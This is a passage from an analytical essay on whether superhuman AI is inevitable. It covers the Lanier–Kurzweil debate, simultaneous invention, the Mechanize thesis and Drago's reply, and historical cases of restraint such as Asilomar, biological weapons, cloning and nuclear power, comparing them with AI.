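Lanier called another problem "brittleness." Software tends to fail completely when something small goes wrong, and large programs accumulate old code that newer code has to work with. Moore's law adds to this problem, which people expected it to solve. Fast-improving hardware pushes companies to release new versions quickly, so programmers take shortcuts instead of planning ahead to spare their successors trouble.

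Lanier also responded to the suggestion that a neural network running on an old operating system might grow large enough to rewrite that system. He argued that in every example he knew, the parts of a system that change quickly cannot change very much. Germs, for example, soon develop resistance to a new drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

Lanier took some comfort in bad software. He thought it would keep almost everyone employed looking after computers, on "a planet of helpdesks", and that it was humanity's best protection against runaway technology. But he feared it would also make life extension so expensive that the very rich would become, in effect, a separate species.

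### Kurzweil's answer

In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) said that Lanier suffered from "engineer's pessimism", a tendency to judge a field by the difficulty of today's work. His example was the human genome. In the mid-1980s, biochemists had spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, so a plan to finish in 15 years seemed absurd to them. But if the amount transcribed doubles every year, the job is complete in the fourteenth year.

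He denied that software was getting worse. In 1985, a speech-recognition program cost $5,000, recognized 1,000 words and required users to pause between them. In 2001, a $50 program recognized 100,000 words and could handle continuous speech. He said computers responded slowly because users kept demanding new functions. In the indexing example, a laptop 100 times as fast would index the original files in 36 seconds.

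Kurzweil estimated that the productivity of software development doubled about every six years. He based this on his own company, where three or four people could do in a few months what a dozen people had needed a year or more to do 25 years earlier. If that means four people for three months instead of twelve people for a year, productivity rose twelvefold, which is one doubling every seven years.

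Kurzweil conceded part of Lanier's point with this estimate. Over 30 years, doubling every six years multiplies software productivity by 32, while doubling every year, the rate Kurzweil gave for hardware, multiplies computing power per dollar by about a billion. He therefore expected the hardware for human-level intelligence by 2020 but the software only around 2030. He put the singularity at perhaps 2040 or 2050 and complained that Lanier had attributed much earlier dates to him.

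Kurzweil's best answer concerned problems whose difficulty grows too fast for any computer. The connections in the brain work at least ten million times more slowly than electronic circuits, yet people recognise faces and follow conversations as they happen. Intelligence therefore cannot depend on solving problems that fast machines cannot solve. The brain makes up for its slow connections by doing a huge number of things at once, and Kurzweil expected engineers to copy its methods.

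He had a similar answer to brittleness. He estimated that only about 23 million bytes of the genome carry useful information, less than Microsoft Word took up. The wiring of an adult brain contains perhaps a million times more information, because the brain organises itself as it encounters the world. Programs such as neural networks could do the same, so programmers would not have to write all of the programs' complexity by hand.

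### What has become of the technical argument

Later events count against Lanier on this point. In October 2026 Google reported that AI wrote most of its production code, although about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The systems that write such code are neural networks, and Lanier had doubted that neural networks could rewrite the software they ran on. He had also written that people had given "absolutely no evidence" that they could write software able to start designing its own successors.

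In a more careful passage, Lanier wrote that he saw no evidence that Moore's law could outrun the problems of software "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". Those achievements came, but faster chips did not produce them automatically. Researchers had to find ways to train large networks, and companies had to decide to pay for the training. Lanier was wrong about how far software would advance, but he was right that better hardware alone would not be enough.

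His reassurance has lost its basis, though. If bad software was humanity's best insurance, the insurance gets weaker as software improves.

### Trends that real choices interrupted

Lanier and Kurzweil spoke one after the other at an event in Atlanta in the autumn of 2000, and Lanier then added *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000). He suspected Kurzweil of choosing points that fitted the curves he wanted. Lanier argued that a pessimist could do the same with space travel by plotting Sputnik, the Apollo landings, the space shuttle and a run of failed Mars missions, and forecasting that exploration would wind down. He also imagined dinosaurs extrapolating their own growth until their descendants could touch the moon.

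Kurzweil replied that adding more machines to his charts made the trends clearer. He thought the dinosaurs were a poor comparison because being bigger does not always help an animal, whereas cheaper computing always helps its users. That benefit explains why people keep wanting better computers, but it does not guarantee that engineers can deliver them.

Lanier's most useful example was a 1966 forecast in *Time* magazine that by 2000, automation would have advanced so far that no American would need to work and every citizen would receive a comfortable income. Technology and productivity did keep growing, roughly exponentially by Lanier's account, but people went on working. He suggested several reasons, mostly social, including public rejection of nuclear energy, unequal distribution of wealth, and a work ethic entrenched in law and habit. Kurzweil answered only that one wrong prediction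 does not discredit every discussion of trends. That is true, but *Time* misjudged the effects of a trend it had predicted correctly, and most of what people want to know about AI concerns its effects.

### Responsibility and the self-fulfilling prophecy

Lanier also expected huge and sudden changes from technology. Unlike his colleagues, he held that whatever happened would be "the responsibility of individual people who do specific things", and he called treating technology as autonomous "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy".

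Chip companies invested because they believed a forecast, but in Lanier's examples people lower their own standards until a machine seems to be in charge. He wrote that Americans borrowed money they did not need because credit-rating programs rewarded borrowers. The programs were crude, but they looked competent because people rearranged their finances to suit them.

Lanier applied the same idea to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A machine can pass because it has become more intelligent or because the judge has become less so. Lanier thought people were already becoming less intelligent in this way whenever they put up with stupid software. His later essay *The Myth Of AI* adds an economic version of the argument. Translators supply the examples that translation programs depend on, but if people credit the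 result to the AI, the money goes to whoever owns the computers. He compared this to an ancient society in which workers built pyramids for a god and an elite benefited.

None of this depends on software staying bad, because people can surrender their judgment to a good program as easily as to a bad one, and perhaps more easily.

Lanier went too far, however, when he wrote that there is "no difference" between machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility. He supported this with three scenarios about swarms of tiny robots, which might run old software, evolve as slowly as living things, or do new things quickly but depend on people. He concluded that people would be in control in all three. He left out robots that do new things without depending on people, because his technical argument had ruled them out. If that argument fails, people might build a machine they cannot control.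 They would still be responsible for building it, just as someone who lights a fire in a dry forest is responsible for the damage even if nobody can put the fire out.

### Whether responsibility includes the power to stop

A person can be fully responsible for one step in a process they cannot stop. The captain of one fishing boat cannot save an overfished stock by staying in port, but he is still responsible for the fish he catches.

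Lanier's moral argument shows that the development of AI consists of things people choose to do, which rules out the common excuse that superhuman AI is inevitable. A researcher who believes this still has to justify helping to build it, just as a thief who takes an unlocked bicycle cannot defend himself by saying that another thief would have taken it, even if that is true. The researcher might succeed, for example by showing that a rival would do it more dangerously, but would still be justifying a choice.

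The argument does not show that enough people can coordinate to stop. Lanier proposed no treaty, ban or other means of coordination, and unlike Joy he did not ask anyone to give up a field of research. A determinist could accept everything he wrote about responsibility and still predict that competition will lead to the same outcome.

Google's figures illustrate the difference. If a human had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, people took part in most of the steps and could have refused. But executives, not the programmers who can reject a change, decide whether Google trains its next model, and those executives are watching other companies.

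Kurzweil thought he and Lanier agreed on this subject. He wrote that he did not consider "any particular story" of the twenty-first century inevitable, only the exponential pace of evolution, including that of technology. He added that "our destiny is in our hands", but that he counted technology as part of those hands. Earlier that year, he had written that computers exceeding the brain would inevitably emerge. His statements about inevitability are consistent if the arrival of such machines is fixed but their effects are open.

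That addition matters a good deal. A programmer who uses a tool is responsible for the result, so in one sense technology is in people's hands. But if machines start making the decisions, destiny could be in "our hands" by Kurzweil's definition even when no human has any say in it, which Lanier would presumably have called abdication.

Lanier compared the futurists' outlook to Marxism, complaining that both offered a complete explanation of life and a doctrine of historical predestination. The comparison is harsh, but it helps explain why people who believe something is inevitable often work so hard for it. Many Marxists thought the revolution was certain and still organised to bring it closer. Yudkowsky likewise thought a singularity would come sooner or later if intelligence survived, and he planned to bring it about by 2010. Belief in predestination need not make people passive, and the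 greater danger is that it may lead them to excuse the harm they do on the way.

### How readers took the essay

Most of the attention went to the essay's technical half. According to the Emergent Epistemology Salon's *Cybernetic Totalism* (2008), *Wired* reprinted the essay in December 2000 with a subtitle about how "stupid software will save the future". Damien Cave's profile *Artificial Stupidity* presented Lanier as a pioneer who thought computers were too dumb to take over the world. Harvey Blume, who reviewed the essay for *The American Prospect*, complained that respondents argued about practical matters and ignored Lanier's objection to totalising theories.

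Two of the replies on Edge did bear on inevitability. *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices* (McCarty, 2000), sent to a mailing list for humanities scholars, includes extracts in which Dennett asked whether Lanier thought the totalists' dream was impossible or thought people should not follow them because they might succeed. Only the second view gives anyone a reason to resist. Dennett suggested combining the two, so that the totalists are wrong about what they will create, but people who take them seriously will create something else that is evil. This fits Lanier's examples, since a society can arrange itself around bad credit-rating software without producing a superhuman machine. Dennett also told Lanier to "grow up and do some real criticism", according to Du Pasquier.

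The historian of technology George Dyson agreed that the world ran on bad code but drew the opposite conclusion to Lanier. In the 1950s, the early computer designer John von Neumann had shown how to build reliable systems from unreliable parts. Dyson thought sloppy code was pushing computers towards the error tolerance of living cells, and so away from a "programmed, deterministic universe". If Dyson was right, this trend undermined both Lanier's reliance on bad software for protection and Kurzweil's timetable.

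Blume saw a dispute about inevitability in Lanier's fourth belief. If evolution works like an algorithm, Blume wrote, then an intelligent animal was almost bound to appear, with AI to follow. Lanier preferred the view of the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who considered human beings an unlikely accident in a process that only produces more variety. But the claim that AI will follow does not depend on intelligent animals having been inevitable. Even if brains arose by accident, engineers who have seen what a brain can do may try to build something like it. Whether they succeed depends on their skill, their money and whether anyone stops them.

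Members of the Extropians' mailing list, many of whom held the beliefs Lanier was attacking, were divided over his essay. Fehlinger (2000), in *A harrumph at the Singularity*, recognised cybernetic totalism as what members called Singularitarian thinking. Alambar (2000), in *Cybernetic Totalism?*, called the essay more of a "hit piece" and asked whether anyone was writing a rebuttal. Mike Lorrey (2000) accused Lanier of "technofascism", as if Lanier wanted governments to forbid AI, which he had not proposed.

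Dan Fabulich (2000), by contrast, praised it as an excellent summary and accepted most of the six beliefs with qualifications. He agreed with Lanier that faster hardware was not yet making software better. He expected that to change once computers reached human intelligence, because more computing power would then mean more minds working on the problem. But he admitted that raising intelligence might be fundamentally hard, in which case the change would be gradual.

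The most thoughtful response came from Anders Sandberg (2000), a Swedish computational neuroscientist. He found some of the criticism "rather tonic" but thought it often missed its target. He pointed out that engineers in every field make mistakes with imperfect tools, and that by Lanier's reasoning their precautions should have buried them in useless safety equipment by now. Still, he agreed that the movement contained a lot of badly thought-out material, and he warned against combining powerful technology with "some technocalyptic manifest destiny". Two days later he wrote that a spiritual drive was probably behind the wish to create AI, and asked for more discussion of the philosophical foundations of transhumanism, the movement to improve human abilities through technology.

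### Speculative ethics and millennial thinking

Later critics developed parts of Lanier's moral argument. In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann described a pattern in writing about the ethics of future technology. A writer raises a possibility, for example that brain implants might read thoughts, then stops treating it as uncertain and demands that people deal with the consequences now. Nordmann objected that ethical attention is scarce, so giving it to remote possibilities leaves less for technologies that already exist.

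Nordmann's criticism also applies to Lanier's fear that the rich would become a separate species. Rebecca Roache, another philosopher, replied in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008) that avoiding speculative scenarios would remove some of the best ways to decide which concerns deserve attention. An unlikely event may matter more than a certain one if it is bad enough. A 1 per cent chance of a harm 1,000 times as great as a present one is, on average, ten times as bad.

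The complaint about wasted attention has lost much of its force for AI, because companies are already selling the technology. But the logical mistake is still easy to make. A forecast that superhuman AI will arrive if nobody slows its development becomes a claim of inevitability when someone drops the condition.

The sociologist James Hughes, himself a transhumanist, took up the religious comparison in *Millennial Tendencies in Responses to Apocalyptic Threats* (2008). Christians who expect a thousand-year age of peace have long disagreed about how it will come. Premillennialists expect catastrophe and then divine rescue, which leaves people little to do but prepare themselves. Postmillennialists expect people to build the better age through their own work. Hughes saw similar patterns in secular thinking about technology and warned against fatalism and trusting in a saviour. But he also thought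 such hopes and fears could motivate people to act against real dangers.

Lanier's categories fit Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 fairly well. The plan had a coming catastrophe, a date, a small group who understood what was happening, and a machine that would save everyone. The resemblance is a reason to check how far the pattern influenced the forecast, but it cannot show that the forecast is false. Fears of nuclear war also resemble prophecies of the end of the world, and nuclear weapons are real. Colin Hales, who was trying to build AI himself, wrote in a message that Du Pasquier quotes that Lanier thought it was religion to believe AI was possible, and "I think it's religion to hope that it can't".

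## What the history of invention shows: simultaneous discovery and technologies held back

Someone can doubt every date that futurists took from computing trends and still believe, based on the history of invention, that superhuman AI is inevitable. Inventors working independently have often made the same thing at about the same time, and governments have often failed to suppress technologies that people wanted. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, Kevin Kelly argued that technology follows a set path, citing simultaneous invention, Moore's law, and the similar order in which ancient societies on different continents acquired their technologies. He admitted that nobody could prove this beyond dispute without a time machine, because proof would require rerunning history and getting the same inventions in roughly the same order.

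### The Mechanize essay

The fullest recent statement of this view comes from the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the entire economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compared humanity to a stream that still reaches the valley floor when people put barriers in its way. They expected humanity to develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses now.

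They started from the fact that inventions depend on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on lens grinding. They then argued that inventions appear soon after they become possible. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each ran a jet engine in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. They estimated that the computing power for a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

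Barnett and his co-authors also cited isolated societies as evidence that a problem often has only one efficient solution. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, cities laid out on a grid, currency, tax officials and a hereditary nobility.

They accepted that people can restrict a technology that has good substitutes, as many countries did with nuclear power, and may be able to delay or regulate others. But they claimed that nobody can prevent a technology that gives its adopters a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage, and they expected AI that replaces workers to give such an advantage. A thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present, while a person with a better vacuum cleaner still cleans one room at a time. They wrote that the only real choice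 is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to start it.

Heilbroner argued in 1967 that inventions follow a fixed order because they depend on earlier ones. This dependence limits what people can build at a given time, but it does not make them build anything. Support for the rest of the determinist argument therefore has to come from simultaneous discovery, isolated societies and the record of attempts to restrain technologies.

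### How often inventors repeat each other

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions that several people made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions exist and does not depend on any one inventor. They also thought nobody could know inventions in advance, which makes their work an odd basis for a forecast.

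The sociologist Robert K. Merton went further in 1961. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post about his work, he proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiple, so those made only once need a special explanation. He still thought a genius could speed up science by doing the work of many lesser scientists.

Barnett and colleagues quote Merton on this point, but they do not mention a condition he set out two years later. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools accumulate and when enough investigators turn their attention to the problem. Knowledge is hard to take back once people have it, but attention depends on who pays for research, what careers it offers and what the law allows.

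A list of examples proves that duplication happens but doesn't show how often. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gathers attempts to measure the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. In structural biology, where researchers register almost every protein structure they solve, 2.9 per cent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. American patent officials ruled on 1,329 disputes between rival inventors, equal to 0.02 per cent of the roughly 6.3 million successful applications filed over the same period.

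In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter examined about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970. For 105 of them, or 55 per cent, he found that somebody else had at least described a workable version or made a serious attempt. For 72, or 38 per cent, somebody else had succeeded or nearly succeeded. He found it hard to tell whether inventors had worked independently, and he generally trusted historians who said they had.

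Much of the gap probably comes from importance. Potter chose inventions that changed the world, and valuable problems attract more people. In structural biology, the most popular group of proteins drew nearly 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy suggested that the yearly chance of duplication might be 10 per cent for an important idea. If the chance stays the same every year, the wait after the first discoverer gives up is easy to work out:

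| Yearly chance that someone else makes the discovery | Chance that nobody makes it within 20 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 693 years |
| 2.5% | 60% | 27 years |
| 10% | 12% | 7 years |

Companies and governments already know that capable AI is valuable, so AI belongs in the last row or beyond it. If OpenAI had never existed, another company would probably have built something like GPT-4 within a few years. The field could almost certainly manage without any one researcher.

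### What simultaneous discovery leaves open

Gray's telephone shows that the invention did not depend on Bell. But both men wanted to build one, were free to do so and expected a patent, so their example doesn't show that the telephone would have been invented if they and everyone like them had faced prison for making it. The same limit applies to every simultaneous invention, because each involved at least two people who were trying.

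The yearly chance in the table also depends on policy. If a law or a loss of funding cut it from 10 to 2.5 per cent, the median wait would rise from about 7 years to 27. Ione (1999), in *Multiple Discovery*, explained that the idea of multiple discovery is meant to convey that scientists work in a community where exchange fosters their discoveries. On this view, duplication is evidence of a shared environment, which people can change.

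The First World War unintentionally cut scientists off from their counterparts in enemy countries. Clancy describes research by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, who found that scientists cut the share of their citations that went to enemy countries' papers by 85 per cent after the war began. The two sides' research topics then became less similar each year. The Cold War had a similar effect on mathematics. Around 1990, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for 20 years to a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet mathematicians had already done a lot of work on such problems.

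The timing of discoveries is also less regular than the cases in the Mechanize essay suggest. Potter, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, says the scientific and technical ingredients of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, had been available for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them in the 1950s. Two Soviet physicists, Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov, worked out the maser independently at about the same time. A discovery can therefore be simultaneous and still come decades after it was first possible. Henry Cavendish found Ohm's law in 1781 but never published it, and Georg Ohm published his own version 46 years later.

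Another problem with the GPT-4 example is that the date on which GPT-4 became possible already reflects people's decisions. Barnett and colleagues inferred the available computing power from the revenue of the chip company Nvidia, and that revenue measures how much customers chose to spend.

The form of an invention can vary. Carl Gustaf de Laval and Charles Parsons invented different types of steam turbine within two years of each other. Clancy compared human knowledge to a tree with a robust trunk and much less certain branches. Two AI systems of equal ability could pursue very different goals, and safety may depend on that difference. Evidence that somebody will build a capable machine is little help in predicting its goals.

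### Bostrom's completion conjecture

Nick Bostrom stated the long-run version of the argument most carefully in a 2009 essay. His technological completion conjecture holds that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

The conjecture is weaker than the Mechanize thesis. It concerns capabilities rather than particular machines. It gives no dates and does not fix the order in which capabilities arrive, because Bostrom accepted that research funding can bring some forward. He also proposed differential technological development, which would be pointless if the order were fixed. The conjecture applies only if development continues, which it would not if people became extinct or civilisation collapsed and never recovered.

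Bostrom called technological completion a conjecture because it could be false. Some possible technology might be too difficult to develop however long people tried. People might also decline to develop a particular technology forever while the rest of science continued, as a permanent ban on superhuman AI would require.

A ban on a technology could hold forever. It will almost certainly fail eventually if the yearly chance of a breach stays constant. But suppose that chance starts at 10 per cent and halves each year as inspectors learn from experience. Multiplying together the chances of getting through each year gives about an 81 per cent chance that nobody ever breaks the ban. Real enforcement rarely improves that quickly, and cheaper computers make breaches more likely. The claim that a ban will eventually fail therefore depends on an assumption about how well restraint holds up over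 time.

### Drago's reply and the partial determinists

Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, answered Mechanize section by section in *Technocalvinism*. He borrowed the name from John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved. He defined technocalvinism as the belief that technological development is preordained, which leaves the people who carry it out blameless.

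Drago's best historical evidence concerns the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues had listed among the inventions that separate civilisations made independently. The peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport, although the Maya built raised roads, one over sixty miles long. Historians often explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago replied that people can push carts and wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the llamas' backs.

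This is a good counterexample to the claim that useful inventions arrive as soon as their ingredients exist. It is weaker evidence against the claim about competition, because the wheel spread after the Spanish brought carts. As Dafoe's theory would predict, people went without wheeled transport only while nobody nearby used it. The companies and states developing AI are not isolated in this way, because they can all watch one another.

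Drago also thought that Barnett and colleagues' thesis was untestable. By their reasoning, if people develop a technology early, it must have offered a decisive advantage, and if they abandon it, it cannot have done so. This objection is fair if people judge the advantage after they know the outcome. But a reader can test the thesis against estimates of value made beforehand, and some of the cases of restraint below allow a rough test.

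His main example of steering was renewable energy, which governments and investors supported until it could compete with coal. He hoped that AI designed to assist workers could follow the same path and compete with AI designed to replace them. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Workshop Labs builds AI meant to work for individual users and the Mechanize essay ends with an invitation for software engineers to apply for jobs.

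Drago saw a contradiction in that invitation, because people who believe a result is inevitable have no need to work for it. They may want it sooner, but then they accept that people can change when it happens.

The advice to hurry therefore depends on whether faster automation would be good. Barnett and colleagues expected great wealth and medical cures that would extend billions of lives, but said little about the risks. More had argued against relinquishment in similar terms in 2000. Drago quoted an earlier article in which Barnett put the chance that wages would fall below subsistence within 20 years at about one in three. Mechanize has answered that taxes and welfare programmes would share the wealth. This prediction about politics may be right, but evidence about the order in which people invent things cannot settle it.

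*Water Above the Ocean* is a reply from a more sympathetic critic, who accepts a good deal of technological determinism. In the essay's example, rice needs irrigation that a large group must organise, while a family can grow wheat alone, and the two crops tend to produce different societies. For the same reason, the critic worries about governments that no longer need their citizens' labour.

The author disagrees with Mechanize about how society should reach automation. Britain was going to lose its empire sooner or later, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while the end of British rule in India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Automating faster leaves less time to prepare, and people who choose speed should defend that choice on its merits. The author thinks the odds of a good outcome are decent and does not want the United States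 to stop alone, so the argument is more for taking responsibility for the pace than for halting.

### Recombinant DNA, biological weapons and cloning

In July 1974 American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying new genes might escape and cause disease. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the risk. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976, then relaxed them as the experiments proved safer than many had feared. By 1982 American regulators had approved human insulin made by modified bacteria.

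As far as anyone knows, scientists everywhere kept to the pause. But it was short and covered only some experiments, which few laboratories had the skill to do. Most of those laboratories depended on public money, and nobody was selling a product yet. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that researchers can delay work long enough to agree on rules, but poor evidence that they can give up something profitable.

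The Soviet Union's secret violation of the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons is the main warning against trusting promises. Much of the forbidden work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

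The Soviet programme shows that a great power can hide a very large violation for more than a decade. Yet the violation did not restart an open race. The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969 and did not rebuild it, even after it learned what the Soviet Union had done. The military advantage was too doubtful to force anyone to follow, because germs are unpredictable and can infect the side that uses them, and because the United States already had nuclear weapons.

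Human cloning is the case that Barnett and colleagues accept as a genuine counterexample. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and many countries then banned human cloning. No global treaty forbids it; the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005. Nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned person in almost thirty years.

Barnett and colleagues replied that cloning would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage. They are right that the temptation to clone is weak. A government that cloned its best scientist would have to wait about 25 years for the clone to finish university. The technique was also very unreliable, since Dolly was the only live lamb from 277 attempts. But they also dismissed one generation as too short a time to learn much from. That may be so for a forecast about the distant future, but a generation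 is far more time than most people who want to make AI safe have asked for.

The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke the similar taboo on germline editing, which means changing an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants can inherit. In November 2018 he announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. He had expected admiration, but scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Other laboratories did not rush to copy him. A norm can recover from one violation that harms only a few people, but a single dangerous AI might do too much harm to allow a recovery.

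### Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

Barnett and colleagues thought nuclear weapons were the true test of control, because no other weapon is nearly as powerful. Several states built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. But states have also given them up or decided against them more often than many people realise. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas counted between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states had started or considered, and reported that states had abandoned most of them. Ten states are known to have built nuclear weapons, and one of them, South Africa, later dismantled its own.

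Several things limited how many states acquired nuclear weapons. Some states relied on an ally's weapons, inspectors monitored civilian reactors under a treaty signed in 1968, and a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to make. Israel also bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. Restraint failed to prevent the invention of nuclear weapons, but it did a lot to limit their spread. Barnett and colleagues' argument depends on the failure to prevent invention, since they claim that somebody will build full automation. People who want rules for a technology that already exists can learn more from how the spread of nuclear weapons was limited.

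States also left some kinds of nuclear weapon unbuilt. The physicist Edward Teller planned a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned weapons that would have scattered radioactive dust. These cases are weaker evidence of restraint than they seem, because a state that can already destroy its enemy's cities gains little from a bigger bomb.

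Nuclear power is one of three cases that the research group AI Impacts has studied in detail. In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the group looks for people or organisations that could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. Rick Korzekwa drew out the lessons in the group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, first published in 2023.

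The United States cancelled a planned reactor at Bodega Bay in California in 1964, Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its plants. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that such decisions forgo $1 billion to $10 billion a year and lead to 1,000 to 10,000 deaths, many presumably caused by pollution from other fuels. Korzekwa reported that American safety rules had made plants ten times as expensive to build.

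Restricting the use of reactors also slowed their improvement. Until about 1970, each doubling of total nuclear capacity cut the cost of a new plant by a constant fraction. Then companies built fewer plants, learned less and found it harder to compete, so they built fewer still. Barnett and colleagues answer that coal and gas were available, which explains why people could refuse nuclear power. This also suggests that a ban is easier to keep if people have a reasonable substitute.

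Geoengineering, which could cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, is a harder case for technological determinists. Korzekwa put the possible benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, about a thousand times the cost. No existing technology cools the planet as quickly. Yet opposition from climate scientists and activists stopped even small experiments, and for decades many scientists would hardly discuss the subject. After a journal editor broke that taboo in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years.

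The other case is challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Korzekwa thought such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Companies waited for conventional trials, largely because of the ethics committees that approve medical research. People blame those committees if a trial they approve goes wrong, but almost never for deaths caused by delay.

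Korzekwa's main doubt about all three cases was that the people who held back would have kept little of the benefit if they had gone ahead. A country that used geoengineering to cool the planet would cool it for its rivals too. Barnett and colleagues restricted their claim to technologies that give their adopters an advantage, so geoengineering does not refute it. But geoengineering does show that a technology can be cheap, available and very valuable to the world, and still go unused.

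### Which cases historians notice

Cases like these cannot show how often restraint succeeds, because nobody knows how many are missing from the record. Maas argued that people underestimate how often it does. People remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop better than those that nobody built. Historians who find an abandoned project may also assume that it would never have worked.

Researchers who look for cases of restraint risk the opposite error of overestimating how often it works. AI Impacts found its candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and reading related work, which will turn up more successes than failures. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases, and wrote that many still needed much more investigation. Some look doubtful. For example, he attributed the decline of early electric cars in the United States partly to drivers who thought petrol engines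 were more masculine, but the short range of the batteries is an obvious alternative explanation. Such lists also miss secret violations, so in 1985 they would have made the ban on biological weapons look more successful than it was.

A made-up example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose people have tried to stop 100 technologies and succeeded with 30. A historian who hears of 90 per cent of the failures and 20 per cent of the successes will count 63 failures and 6 successes, a success rate of 9 per cent. A researcher who looks for cases of restraint and finds 80 per cent of the successes and 20 per cent of the failures will count 24 successes and 14 failures, a success rate of 63 per cent. Both estimates are far from the true rate of 30 per cent, even though both people reported their cases accurately.

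Barnett and colleagues selected three cases of their own: Catholic monarchs who censored the printing press but could not stop Protestantism, British laws against exporting industrial machinery, and American restrictions on encryption software in the 1990s. In each case, people got around the rules by copying or smuggling. Books, machine designs and software are easy to copy, so these examples are most relevant to technologies that consist mainly of information.

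### How AI compares

The cases suggest that restraint is easier when developers expect little profit, when outsiders can see what they are doing, and when the work needs something scarce. The table roughly compares the cases on those points.

| Technology | Gain to the developer | Ease of detection | Scarce input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Scientific reputation, little profit yet | Low | Specialist skill |
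| Biological weapons | Uncertain military value | Low | Specialist skill |
| Human cloning | Small and slow | Moderate | Human eggs, specialist skill |
| Nuclear weapons | Very large military value | Fairly high | Enriched uranium or plutonium |
| Nuclear power | Large, but with substitutes | Very high | Reactors and fuel |
| Advanced AI | Very large commercial and military value | High for data centres, low for what runs on them | Advanced chips and electricity |

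Commercial value is the biggest difference between AI and the technologies that were held back. A commenter on the LessWrong post *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* pointed out that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and probably recover its costs a few years later, far sooner than the builder of a nuclear plant could. Korzekwa also expected companies to keep more of the value of AI than of nuclear power or geoengineering. When he wrote, annual funding for AI was around $100 billion, a small fraction of what the largest American technology companies have since committed to spend.

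Maas found that states and companies had often abandoned projects that offered an uncertain route to a distant goal and nothing useful to sell along the way. AI developers can sell each improvement as they make it. Maas also wrote that strong public aversion and control by a single institution had helped restrain past technologies, but thought both were weaker for AI.

A large data centre is as hard to hide as a power station, but its purpose may be harder to identify. An inspector can recognise a nuclear plant early in its construction, whereas, as Korzekwa noted, a data centre that trains a new AI may look much like one that updates a search engine. Outsiders would need to know what the chips are doing, which requires the owner's cooperation or new technical methods.

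The supply of chips is the closest parallel to uranium. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a few factories use them to make most of the world's supply. A government or group of governments that controlled exports of these machines and chips could limit who trains the largest models. The parallel ends once a model is trained, because the finished model is a file, and anyone who steals it can copy it as easily as the encryption software that spread despite American export controls. Better methods also reduce the number of chips needed for a given result, while a nuclear bomb will always need uranium or plutonium.

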